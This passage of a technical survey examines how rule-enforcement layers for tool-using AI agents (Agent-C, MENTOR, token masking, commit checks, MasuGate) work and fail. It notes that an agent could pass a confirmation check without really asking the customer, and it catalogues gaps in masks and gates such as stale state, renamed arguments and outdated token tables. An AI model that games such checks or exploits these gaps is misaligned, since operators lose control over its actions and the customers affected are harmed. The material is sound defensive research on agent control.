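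The retail results are better evidence that Agent-C helps agents do their work, since an agent that does nothing passes only 6% of those tasks. DynaGuard's agent passed 9.6%, only slightly more than an idle one.

### How much the 100% shows

Kamath and colleagues measured conformance by analysing each finished trace. If that analysis applied the same formal rules that Agent-C enforces, the theorem already implies a score of 100%. The experiment found no bugs in the software, but in that case it couldn't have revealed a bad rule.

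Parts of the policy are also hard to express as rules about tool calls. For example, the agent must get the customer's explicit approval before it changes an order. Agent-C can't detect approval in the conversation, so the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record that the customer agreed. The solver checks only that this call came before the change, so an agent that calls the tool without asking the customer passes the check but still breaks the policy.

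The policy also forbids the agent from making up information, which it can do without calling any tool. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), another evaluation on τ-bench, audits agents' actions separately from what they said about the policy. Agent-C's guarantee covers only the actions.

Automatically written rules can contain gaps that tests miss. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy and the tool descriptions. With these rules, Qwen3-8B scored 100% for conformance and 42.1% for utility, the same as with hand-written rules. The researchers print both versions of the rule for `get_user_details`, which opens a customer's profile, and describe both as correct. However, the hand-written rule requires the profile to belong to the user found by the earlier lookup, while the model's version requires only that some lookup succeeded. As printed, the model's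 version would let a customer who gave her own email address see a stranger's profile. The test used only ordinary customers, who had little reason to try this.

The harm results are more independent of the rules, because the researchers listed the malicious actions for each scenario by hand. But they also wrote the scenarios, using the same policy the rules came from. By the earlier 3/p estimate, finding no harm in 34 scenarios shows only that the harm rate is below about 9% for attacks like these.

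The comparison with AgentSpec has a similar weakness. AgentSpec is also deterministic, so a score of 84% means its rules missed some of the policy. Kamath and colleagues attribute such gaps to AgentSpec's language, which can't refer to the tools' stored state. They also wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and a specialist in that system might have covered more of the policy.

### From a written manual to a game

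Agent-C blocks wrong calls but gives the agent little help in finding the right one. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, present a system that does both. It starts from a manual written for people, such as a company's rules for booking travel. In their main example, an employee wants to fly from Toronto to Chicago in business class, and the manual has three rules:

- The agent must check the distance before it books anything.
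- It may not book a flight for a distance under 500 km.
- It may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

MENTOR expresses rules about order in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. With x and y for the two cities, the first rule becomes

$$\neg\,\text{booked}(x, y)\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{checked}(x, y)$$

The operator **W**, "weak until", forbids a booking until the agent has checked the distance, and forbids it throughout if the agent never does. The software tracks each pair of cities separately, so a distance check for Toronto and Montreal doesn't permit a booking to Chicago. Another operator, "eventually", expresses the agent's duty to make the booking, which stays open until the booking system confirms it. MENTOR states the business-class rule separately, as a constraint on the booking call's arguments,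 and Z3 checks that constraint.

Claude Opus 5 translated the manuals in three roles. A translator wrote the rules, an evaluator wrote example traces and labelled them as compliant or not, and an orchestrator settled disagreements between them. This loop gives some evidence that the rules fit the manual, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't proof. Compliance dropped when they used weaker models for the translation.

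The software then turns the temporal rules into a game on a graph. At some points the agent chooses a call, and at others the environment determines the outcome, such as the distance a tool returns. Each point in the graph records what the rules still require. The software marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it brings an unmet requirement closer to being met. At the start of the Chicago task, both booking tools are unsafe and the distance check is progressing. The agent's signal that it has finished, which MENTOR treats as another call, remains unsafe until the booking succeeds.

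The game is built in advance, but it needs facts that may arrive as ordinary prose, such as the employee's request or a tool's written answer. Another language model, the labeller, converts these into a fixed vocabulary during the run, and its mistakes cause enforcement errors. In a domain called Sneaky Sasquatch, the agent based on Qwen3 completed 80% of tasks correctly in all three runs with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, but only between 2% and 7% with untrained open models as labellers. It did better than that with no shield at all, completing at least 33% by an even stricter measure.

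### Text feedback and token masking

MENTOR has two ways to apply its verdicts. In one, called the prompt shield, the software checks each finished call and blocks it if it breaks a rule. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent the relevant passage of the manual and a suggested call. For example, it suggests a distance check for the same cities if the agent tries to book a train too early, or the same booking in economy if the agent tries to book business class. After an allowed call, the software reminds the agent of any open duties.

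The name is misleading because this version combines advice with a gate that blocks forbidden calls. Token masking blocks them too, so comparing the two doesn't test whether instructions alone are enough.

The software enforces duties less strictly than it blocks forbidden calls. It prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, but only up to a limit. In one of the benchmarks, this block ends after 25 calls.

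The token shield adds two changes to the model's probabilities. It masks a token in a tool's name if every name the text could still become is unsafe, and it masks tokens that would complete an argument value identified as unsafe. It also boosts tokens that lead to a progressing call. With p for the original probability, the new probability of token v is proportional to

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \text{ is masked} \\ p(v) + \eta\, b(v) & \text{if } v \text{ is boosted} \\ p(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

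Anand and colleagues set η to 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and increases at each step where the agent doesn't make the progressing call.

Suppose the operations agent has to ask the operator before it deletes anything. In the earlier example, masking "delete" alone raised the probability of "ask" only from 9% to 12%. Adding the boost raises it to 47%, and to 62% at the next step if the agent hasn't asked by then. The boost doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask, so only the mask is a hard constraint.

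### When masking helped and when it didn't

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on eight sets of tasks from three benchmarks. Their main measure counts a task only if the agent gets it right in all five runs. The first table gives the percentage of tasks that Llama 3.1, an older model with 8 billion parameters, got right by this measure in each of the MANTRA benchmark's four domains. GPT-4.1 was the labeller for both shields.

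| MANTRA domain | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 21 | 9 | 42 |
| Retail | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Airline | 20 | 36 | 57 |

Llama 3.1 often kept repeating blocked calls despite the advice, and masking made it harder to repeat them. It is uncertain whether the prompt shield hurt Llama 3.1 in Sneaky Sasquatch, because another table in the paper lists its score without a shield as 7%.

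The three other open models followed advice better. Across their 12 results on MANTRA, the prompt shield scored higher than the token shield in nine, lower in two and the same in one. The pattern was even clearer on AgentOrca, a benchmark with banking and healthcare tasks. Each cell gives the banking score, then the healthcare score.

| Model | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|
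| Llama 3.1 | 0 / 0 | 76 / 85 | 43 / 59 |
| Qwen3 | 37 / 23 | 80 / 92 | 63 / 79 |
| Qwen3.6 | 82 / 87 | 90 / 92 | 84 / 90 |
| Gemma 4 | 33 / 15 | 80 / 82 | 67 / 74 |

Text feedback beat token masking in every case, even for Llama 3.1, although the gaps for Qwen3.6 are within the margin of error. This is surprising because the token shield also checks finished calls and returns the same advice. Adding masks and boosts to a gate that already returned good advice seems to have made these agents perform worse.

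The experiment can't isolate the cause. The token shield both masks and boosts, and no test separated the two. The researchers also switched off top-p sampling for the token shield, because top-p might otherwise have discarded every token the mask allowed. Agents with the token shield could therefore draw improbable tokens that the other agents could not. Anand and colleagues warn that a token shield can harm performance if it doesn't match the model's exact tool-call format.

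The prompt shield needs no access to probabilities, so it could also be tested on two commercial models. GPT-5.4 mini improved in all four MANTRA domains, for example from 34% to 61% in the airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 3 to 14 points.

MENTOR usually beat the other systems in the MANTRA tests, mainly because those systems blocked calls without showing the agent how to proceed. In a task where the agent should have booked economy, AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in five of those the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard's judge once blocked 50 calls in a row because it misread a rule about confirmation. Progent's rules checked that the travel class was valid but not that it was permitted.

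In one of the exceptions, AgentSpec with Qwen3.6 reached 84% on single runs in Operations, ahead of 79% for the prompt shield and 74% for the token shield.

There is no direct comparison between MENTOR and Agent-C. Anand and colleagues write that Agent-C's developers hadn't released their code, although Kamath and colleagues link to a repository in their abstract.

### Why the finished call still needs a check

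A third benchmark, SOP-Bench, shows the risk of checking the names of tools but not their arguments. In its hospital tasks, the agent has to look up facts such as a patient's insurance status and pass the results to a registration tool. The simulated tool returned the right answer whatever the agent passed to it, and the scorer never read the arguments. Anand and colleagues found that in 68% of the runs scored as successful for Qwen3 without a shield, the agent had registered a patient with details that didn't match the lookups. In a real hospital, those calls would have created false records, even though the agent had called the right tools. With the prompt shield, no successful run had this fault.

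A mask can also constrain arguments, but MENTOR's token shield handles each one separately. Suppose the operations agent may scale the reporting service to zero copies but must keep at least one copy of the order database running. Since "orders" is an acceptable service and 0 is an acceptable number of copies, a mask that checks each argument alone allows both, and the agent can write a call that shuts down the order database. MENTOR therefore still checks every finished call. This check also catches unsafe values that the mask missed, since the mask covers only values the software identified before the model began to write.

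An exact mask would avoid this weakness. Under the prefix rule, it would bar the value 0 for the number of copies once the text contains "orders". Exact masks are difficult because there are so many combinations to check. With 50 services and ten possible numbers of copies, the software has to check 500 pairs, and a third argument with 20 values would raise that to 10,000 combinations.

The software can avoid most of this work by waiting until the model has written part of the call. For a refund, the format could require the order number to come before the payment method. When the model has written the order number, the software looks up how the customer paid and masks every method except that one and the customer's own gift cards. This takes one query, instead of one for every order in the database. The model then can't pair the order with a forbidden payment method, and it can choose among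 the permitted methods without a failed attempt.

Some conditions don't fit this pattern. If a rule limits the total of several refunds in one call, the range permitted for the last amount depends on all the earlier ones. Software could compute that range as the model writes, but each such rule would need special code, whereas checking the finished call only requires adding up the amounts.

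## Keeping a mask correct while the system changes

While the model is writing a refund, software may look up how the customer paid. The answer is correct when the database returns it, but on a live system it can change before the refund goes through. A mask is stale if the software computed it from system data that has since changed. A stale mask can let a harmful call through even though every part of the masking worked.

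The table shows the stages of one deletion by the operations agent, assuming that the model reasons for eight seconds and then writes the call at about 100 tokens a second.

| Time | Event | vol-23 on the platform | vol-23 in the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The software asks the storage platform which volumes are free | free | free |
| 0.01 s | The engine computes the mask | free | free |
| 0.01–8 s | The model reasons about the disk-space alert | free | free |
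| 6 s | A colleague attaches vol-23 to a new reporting service | in use | free |
| 8–8.4 s | The model writes a call to delete vol-23 | in use | free |
| 8.5 s | The platform deletes vol-23 | deleted | free |

The soundness proof still holds here because the call was in the engine's copy of L, the set of allowed calls. But that copy was out of date by the time the model began to write. Agent-C's theorem excludes this case by assuming that no other process changes the tools' state.

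The software can easily shrink the gap from 8.5 seconds to half a second by querying the platform's state when the model opens the call, instead of before the model starts reasoning. If somebody attaches a given free volume about once an hour, at random, that would happen during the longer gap in roughly one deletion in 420, and during the shorter gap in one in 7,200. Real changes may be less random, because a low-disk alert that prompts the agent to look for free volumes to delete may also prompt a colleague to look for one to use.

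The software could refresh L before every token. The stop token is then available only if the text is in the latest version of L, so a finished call is allowed as of its last token. However, the earlier argument that the model can always finish relied on L staying the same. If the colleague attaches vol-23 when the model has already written `vol-2`, no free volume's name starts with that text any more, so the mask blocks every token and the software has to abandon the call. Even if the model finishes the call, the state can change before the call reaches the platform.

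### How often agents act on old information

Programmers call this problem a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in ten open-source browser agents, using nine constructed pages and five real websites that changed while the agent was planning. On one page, a subscription pop-up appeared where a link had been. On another, a ticket's price rose from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit.

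All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Three handled pop-ups and shifting layouts because they selected parts of the page by an internal reference instead of a screen position, but they still bought at the wrong price and submitted expired passwords.

The researchers then tried two remedies on one of the agents. A warning in the prompt about page updates made no measurable difference. Monitors that recorded changes during planning, and cancelled the action if they found any, reduced failed cases from 14 to none over ten runs of each. About 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click, compared with around ten seconds of planning. This method can't eliminate the gap because browsers offer no way to combine the check and the click into one step. It also cancels actions after harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement.

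Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something the agent had read earlier. Combining rewritten prompts, merged tools and a monitor for risky pairs of tools reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. Merging two tools into one, so that the model doesn't reason between them, cut the average delay between the two operations from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, but a better model wouldn't remove this delay.

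Refreshing the mask also leaves old facts in the model's input. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 40 tasks in which a file changed just after the agent had read it. With the old text still in the input, the models answered 20, 15 and 24 tasks correctly, respectively. When a notice told them that the file had changed, they answered between 23 and 31 correctly. With Concord, a system that corrects or removes the outdated text, every model answered all 40 correctly.

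If the operations agent's input still lists vol-23 as free, the model may keep trying to delete it even though the refreshed mask blocks the deletion. Correcting the list fixes this, but editing earlier text loses some of the cached computation that Manus's developers wanted to keep.

### Commit checks

Closing the gap requires the test and the change to be a single operation, which only the live system can provide. A commit check is a condition that the live system evaluates at the moment it writes an effect. If the storage platform keeps its records in a database, the deletion could look like this:

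```
UPDATE volumes SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 'vol-23' AND attached_to IS NULL AND deleted = false
```

The database checks the conditions on the record and changes it in one statement. If the colleague's attachment arrives first, no record matches, so nothing changes and the agent's runtime receives a result showing that the deletion failed. If the deletion arrives first, the colleague has to choose another volume because vol-23 is gone, which is inconvenient but breaks no rule.

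*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares conditions that such a check can use. A global version check keeps one counter for the whole system and refuses the write if anything has changed since the agent read the state. A per-record check keeps a counter for each record, so it refuses the write only if vol-23's record has changed. A third check tests the safety condition itself, as the statement above does. The table shows how each check would treat three changes that could happen before the agent deletes vol-23.

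| Change before the deletion | Global version | Record version | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague attaches vol-23 to a service | Block | Block | Block |
| A colleague edits vol-23's description | Block | Block | Allow |
| A monitoring program stores a reading elsewhere | Block | Allow | Allow |

Their test system, ShiftGuard, covers 16 operations, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting a role. It pairs each kind of harmful change with a harmless one. Three small models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, proposed 3,456 actions. The researchers saved these proposals and replayed them under every check, so any difference in the results came from the checks.

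They also ran scripted proposals on the PostgreSQL database, with a second program timed to make its change between the check and the write. They tested each check on 3,520 attempts, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless one and 320 no change. The first and last columns below are shares of all attempts.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
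| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check in the application, then an unconditional write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global version | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Record version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Safety condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The method in the second row works like the gate described earlier, which queries the platform and then runs the call. It did no better than no check, because every harmful change came after the query. When other programs made changes at random times instead, at most 0.2% of its writes were unsafe, compared with 66% of unchecked writes in one busy configuration of that test. A gate that queries the platform just before the call therefore prevents most accidents, but offers little protection against someone who can time the change.

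Testing the safety condition gave the best results, partly because the scorer also counted an attempt as successful if the other program had already produced the desired result. The record version's figure was 80% because four-fifths of the harmless changes in the test touched the relevant record. On a quieter system, the record check would block far less often. In the random-timing test with 16 other writers, the check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless and 45.5% when seven-tenths were.

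All three checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds in the median case, far less than the model needs to write a single token.

### Conditions that nobody declared

The safety-condition check prevented every unsafe write when its declared conditions covered the hazard. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards outside those conditions, such as an approval that expires before the agent grants a role, and the check let all five through in every trial. The two version checks blocked three of the five, even though nobody had anticipated those hazards, because the changes involved also updated the record's counter.

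All three checks missed the other two hazards, in which the important fact was in a different table. In one, a file gained a new user after the agent had found it unused. The operations agent would face the same problem if the platform stored attachments in a separate table, because attaching vol-23 would add a row there without changing vol-23's own record.

One repair is to make the deletion search the other table too. This blocked all 100 deletions that began after the new reference was saved, but it failed in all 100 trials where the deletion and the save overlapped, because the database could search a snapshot taken before the save.

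Locking the file's record solved this. The program that adds a reference and the program that deletes the file each had to take the lock before doing so, and the deleting program searched for references only after it had the lock. With the lock in place, none of the 100 overlapping deletions was unsafe, and the median time rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The method works only if every program that attaches volumes uses the lock, so an operator who controls only the agent can't set it up alone.

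For an irreversible deletion, it would be sensible to require both that the record hasn't changed and that a safety condition holds. This will cause some needless refusals, after which the agent rereads the record and tries again. Some services don't support conditional writes. For those, the best substitute is a delay before the effect becomes permanent, like the 48 hours Railway now allows.

### Version numbers and refusals

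A version check requires the number of the version the agent saw. In one variant, Zheng and colleagues took this number from the model's proposal, and 4.9% of all replayed decisions led to unsafe writes. When the runtime instead recorded the number at the time of reading, no decisions led to unsafe writes.

In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a different version number from the one it had been shown. Suppose vol-23's record is at version 17 when the agent reads it, but the model writes 18. If the colleague's attachment then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the database allows the deletion. Phi-4-mini's rate of unsafe writes was 14.7%, while the Qwen and Gemma models almost always copied the number correctly and had rates of 1.1% or lower.

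These proposals already used constrained JSON output. The mask ensured that each proposal was well formed, but the number in it could still be wrong. OpenAI advises letting code fill in any value the application already has. That advice applies here too, and following it is simpler than adding the correct number to the mask.

The models' confidence separated safe from unsafe proposals about as well as chance. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, proposed unsafe actions at the same 41.7% rate as the smaller Gemma. These proposals aren't failures of reasoning, because the model has no information about changes that happen after it reads the state.

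The wording of a refusal affects the agent's next step. Researchers tested four small models in cases where a harmful change had blocked an action and repeating the action would never have been safe.

| Information returned to the model | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version changed, plus a reading from a copy that may be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version changed, plus the current state | 26.6% |
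| A required condition failed, plus the current state | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, plus the value found | 1.6% |

A good message for the operations agent would be "The platform refused to delete vol-23 because the reporting service now has it attached." The software should also recompute the mask before the next attempt, since the refusal shows that the old one was stale.

### When two permitted actions break a rule together

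Some rules depend on a total that several agents share. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each request a transfer of one credit. The software checks both requests while the total is still 9 and allows both, which brings the total to 11.

Peng and Wu call this stale authorisation, because each agent acts on a permission whose basis no longer holds. Masks computed for the two agents at the same moment would have the same fault. Comparing record versions might not reveal it, because the transfers come from different accounts and neither changes the account record checked for the other.

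The remedy, a system called MasuGate, requires the people who provide each tool to declare which shared facts its actions read and change. Rules can read shared facts only through declared functions, so the software can work out what each decision depends on. If W is the set of facts that action i changes and R is the set that the rule for action j reads, the two conflict when

$$W_i \cap R_j \neq \varnothing$$

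MasuGate locks the relevant facts before it checks the rule and keeps them locked until the effect is complete. The second transfer has to wait, and by the time MasuGate checks it, the total is 10, so MasuGate refuses it. The result is always one that the actions could have produced by running one at a time, each checked against the state immediately before it. Actions on unrelated facts can still run at the same time.

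In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that had room for 50. In a conventional setup, the policy engine Cedar checked each request against a total supplied by the application and let through about 81 on average. MasuGate let through exactly 50, as did a single lock on the whole system. The lock was slower than MasuGate when each action took longer. With 10 milliseconds of work per action, MasuGate completed 86 actions a second and the lock completed 53.

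Human approval makes the gap much longer. Suppose the operator approves the deletion of vol-23 an hour after the agent asked, and the colleague attached the volume in the meantime. MasuGate can check the rule again when the approval arrives, which is safe but may waste the operator's decision. In a test with rival actions during the wait, rechecking invalidated every pending approval. MasuGate can also reserve what the action needs, which preserved every approval in the test. Reserving vol-23 would stop anyone from attaching it until the operator answered, so reservations need a time limit.

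The guarantee covers only changes that go through MasuGate. An administrator who edits the database directly bypasses MasuGate, as does a tool whose provider forgot to declare a fact. Peng and Wu tested MasuGate with scripted workloads and no language models.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, reports a similar result with real agents. Three agents sharing a limit of 20 command runs exceeded it in all five trials. When they were shown the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four trials. When the software kept the count and refused the 21st run, no trial exceeded the limit.

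Heng also tested what happens after the write. In simulated telephone-support tasks, something quietly reversed a change the agent had already made. Agents whose calls were checked only at the time of the call scored 0.07 out of 1, because they treated the job as finished. Agents that received a notice of the reversal scored 1.00. A commit check covers only the instant of the write, so an agent that depends on a lasting effect has to check later that the effect is still in place.

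### New, renamed and altered tools

Other changes happen over weeks but can leave a mask wrong for every call until someone notices. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. MCP's main development kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

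An agent's client software asks each server for a list of tools. The list now has to include a field called `ttlMs`, which says how many milliseconds the client may treat the list as fresh. After that, the client should fetch the list again the next time it needs it. A server can also announce that its list has changed, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) specifies that a client receives these notices only if it opts in by opening a stream for them.

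Neither method ensures an up-to-date list. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* calls the time limit "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee", because a server may change its tools before the limit expires. It also allows a client to keep using an expired list if it can't fetch a new one. Using an expired list may be reasonable for a search tool, but a mask should bar `delete_volume` until the client has a current definition of it.

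Some clients may also ignore the notices they receive. In a forum post, *MCP*, a user reports that Cursor's command-line agent didn't fetch the new list until the session restarted. The revision's promise of at least twelve months' warning before removals covers only features of the protocol, so a server's owner can still rename a tool without warning.

If the vendor renames `delete_volume` to `remove_volume`, the mask should bar `remove_volume` by default, as it would any other new tool.

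A renamed argument is more dangerous. Suppose `volume_id` becomes `volume`, and the engine builds its grammar from the new definition but still looks for `volume_id` when applying the list of free volumes. It finds no such argument, so it skips the list and accepts any text as the volume's name, including vol-17. The agent's calls then work normally, so no error message reveals the missing rule. The engine should refuse to build a grammar for the tool whenever part of a rule matches nothing in the definition.

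New arguments need the same caution. If `delete_volume` gains an optional `force` argument that detaches a volume before deleting it, a mask generated from the new definition would automatically permit `force`. The operator can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of each reviewed tool definition and blocking the tool if the fingerprint changes. Under the MCP revision, servers should return tools in a fixed order, which also makes whole lists easier to compare.

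A fingerprint can't detect a change in what the tool does. Railway's delay made an existing request safer, but removing such a delay would also leave the tool's name, arguments and description unchanged. Only a test deletion on a spare volume would reveal that the delay was gone.

### Changed permissions

If an administrator revokes the agent's permission to delete volumes, an outdated mask still lets the agent write the delete call, but the platform should refuse it. As long as the platform checks current permissions when it performs the action, the only harm is a wasted attempt.

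Zheng and colleagues tested a setup where this condition did not hold. One service checked the permission, and a separate database then made the change without checking again. When a revocation arrived between the two steps, the change still went through. This happened in 9.1% of all attempts in the test with forced timing, and in at most 0.5% with random timing. A check that read permissions from an outdated cache also missed revocations. The remedy is to include the permission in the commit check, or to have the database verify proof of a current permission before it writes.

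A mask built from the agent's role can become too permissive when the role gains new permissions. If an administrator gives the role access to the backup archive so that a colleague who shares the role can work on it, the mask may also let the agent change the archive from the next step onwards. Recomputing the mask at every step makes this error take effect sooner. A versioned rule set can prevent it by treating the role as an upper limit and requiring a separate, reviewed change before the agent may use a new permission.

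A shared cache can also mix up permissions, so that an agent working for an ordinary user receives a mask built from an administrator's tools. To prevent this, MCP lets a server mark a tool list as private to one user, and a cache must not give that list to anyone else.

### A new model or tokenizer

When the operator changes the model, the mask has to change too, because it uses the ID numbers of tokens in one model's vocabulary. The rule set doesn't refer to tokens, so it can stay the same. Suppose all volumes are in use, and the engine has saved a table that bars token 5,021 after "delete" because that token is "_vol" in the old model. If the new model uses 5,021 for "_snap", the old table blocks the deletion of snapshots and permits the deletion of volumes.

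An engine that applies the prefix rule to the new vocabulary will compute the right table, but a table saved for speed may have been built for the old vocabulary. The engine should store a fingerprint of the vocabulary with each table and use the table only when the fingerprint matches the current vocabulary.

A new model can also use a different marker to open a tool call. If the engine still looks for the old marker, it treats the new model's calls as ordinary text and applies none of the masking rules to them. A runtime that has been updated for the new model will still recognise the calls and run them. The failure may go unnoticed as long as the agent behaves well.

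A test before the switch can find both faults without running the model. The operator writes a set of forbidden calls in the new model's format and splits each one into tokens in several of the ways the vocabulary allows. The engine then processes each version one token at a time and must mask at least one token before the call is complete. A set of allowed calls goes through the same test, and the engine must not mask any of their tokens.

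### Replaying traces and comparing verdicts

Old traces provide realistic calls for these tests. The operator replays them whenever the rules, tools or model change, and examines every call that the old and new masks treat differently. Each trace has to include the state of the system when the agent made the call, such as the list of free volumes. Otherwise, the new mask would check a deletion from last month against the volumes attached today.

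It also has to record which version of the rule set applied, so that the operator can tell an intended difference from a fault. This is easier if the rules are separate from the tools' code. Peng and Wu made five typical changes to a spending policy, such as extending its period from a day to a week. In MasuGate, which keeps the rules separate, the changes took 18 lines in the rules and 4 in the trusted code that carries out actions. When the rules were written into the trusted code, all 22 changed lines were in that code. Peng and Wu used 23 tests to check that the rules in MasuGate behaved as intended.

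Old traces contain few dangerous calls and no calls to newer tools. The operator has to add both kinds by hand, starting with a call that deletes vol-17 for every new tool that can delete anything.

While the agent is running, the gate continuously tests the mask. If the gate refuses a call that the mask allowed, either the state changed while the model was writing or the mask or the gate has a fault. The timing of the refusals helps distinguish these causes. A few scattered refusals that coincide with recorded attachments suggest ordinary delays, and the operator can reduce them by reading the state later. A sudden increase right after a software update suggests a renamed argument or an outdated token table, and the operator should stop the agent until someone has found the cause.

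The gate's refusals reveal only calls that the mask should have blocked. A call that the mask wrongly blocks never reaches the gate, so it leaves no such record. To find these errors, the software can regularly run the gate's check on actions that the mask bars, without executing them. If the gate would allow the deletion of vol-170 but the mask has barred it all week, the mask is probably using an outdated list. This comparison can't find an error in a rule that the mask and the gate share.

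## What masking does to the choices that remain

Removing the barred call also changes how often the agent makes each of the remaining calls, even when the mask is fully up to date. A call the model would rarely have chosen can become the most likely one.

Suppose every volume is in use, so the rule bars `delete_volume`, and consider only the choice of tool. The model's first token is "delete_" with probability 0.7 or "restart_service" with probability 0.3. After "delete_", it writes "volume" with probability 0.95 or "snapshot" with probability 0.05. Out of 1,000 unmasked drafts, about 665 would name `delete_volume`, 35 `delete_snapshot` and 300 `restart_service`.

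One way to enforce the rule is to discard the 665 barred drafts. Of the 335 that remain, 35 (about 10%) delete a snapshot. This method, called conditioning, preserves the model's relative proportions among the allowed calls.

A token mask, by contrast, allows "delete_" because that token can still lead to `delete_snapshot`, so the model writes it 70% of the time. The mask then blocks "volume", leaving "snapshot" as the only continuation.

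| Tool | No mask | Conditioning | Token mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_volume` | 66.5% | 0% | 0% |
| `delete_snapshot` | 3.5% | 10.4% | 70% |
| `restart_service` | 30% | 89.6% | 30% |

The mask moves all of `delete_volume`'s probability to `delete_snapshot` and none to `restart_service`. The agent breaks no rule, but it deletes snapshots 20 times as often as it would without the mask. The distortion grows with the probability the model gives the barred call. If "volume" had a probability of 99.9% after "delete_", conditioning would give `delete_snapshot` only 0.2%, while the mask would still give it 70%.

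### What the mask leaves out

*Attention Meets Reachability* gives the exact correction. Let h(u) be the probability that the model, writing without a mask from the text u, would finish with an allowed call. Conditioning then chooses the next token v with probability

$$p(v \mid u, \text{allowed}) = p(v \mid u)\,\frac{h(uv)}{h(u)}$$

In the example, h is 0.05 after "delete_" and 1 after "restart_service". At the start, h is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.335. The corrected probability of "delete_" is therefore 0.7 × 0.05 / 0.335, or 10.4%. A mask checks only whether h is above zero, so it treats a token that almost always leads to a barred call the same as one that never does.

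The same paper proves that masking and conditioning agree at a given step exactly when h is the same for every allowed token. It also shows that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them at one step is at most the natural logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. Here the ratio is 20, so the limit is 3.0, and the actual divergence is about 1.0.

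Conditioning rescales the probabilities that the model assigned with the definition of `delete_volume` in its input, so the result may differ from what the model would do if the tool had never existed. If the operator removed the definition, the model might reason differently from the start and ask for more storage. Conditioning is still a much better guide to the model's preferences among the allowed calls than the 70% from the mask.

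### The ordering claim in the Auton framework

Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, describe an agent design that gives unsafe actions zero probability during generation. They claim that the constrained agent ranks the safe actions in the same order as the original model.

Their formula supports the claim. With π(a) for the probability of a whole action and C for the set of safe actions, it is

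$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{x \in C} \pi(x)} \quad \text{for } a \in C$$

Masking conditions the model's distribution on the action being safe. It divides each safe action's probability by the total probability of all safe actions, 0.335 in the example, so `restart_service` remains more than eight times as likely as `delete_snapshot`.

However, Cao and colleagues implement the design by masking tokens, which is a different calculation. Under a token mask, `delete_snapshot` becomes more than twice as likely as `restart_service`, reversing their order. The claim holds when the software rescales whole actions, and it holds for the tokens that compete at a single step, since a mask keeps their proportions. With token masking, it fails for actions that take several tokens to write, as nearly every tool call does. In the strategy games described earlier, each choice had its own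 score, so the two calculations gave the same answer.

The error doesn't weaken the framework's safety guarantee, because both calculations give barred actions a probability of zero. But an operator who relied on the ordering claim might expect the agent to take the model's next choice, when the agent may do something else.

### Correcting the probabilities

Researchers who generate code and other structured text have worked on this problem for several years. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the task of producing allowed outputs in the proportions that conditioning would give. When they asked the model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. When they used a mask to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model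 began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000.

Nobody can compute h exactly for long texts, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates it from earlier drafts. It starts by assuming that h is 1 for every allowed token, which is equivalent to ordinary masking. As it writes each draft, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates to match. In the example, the mask removes 95% of the probability at the step after "delete_". Once a draft has passed through "delete_", ASAp lowers h from 1 to 0.05, and the next draft begins with "delete_" only 10% of the time.

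This method's first draft is no better than an ordinary mask's, so the agent's software would have to produce and discard drafts before it ran anything. It would also have to start again at the next call, because the agent's input will have changed, which changes the model's probabilities.

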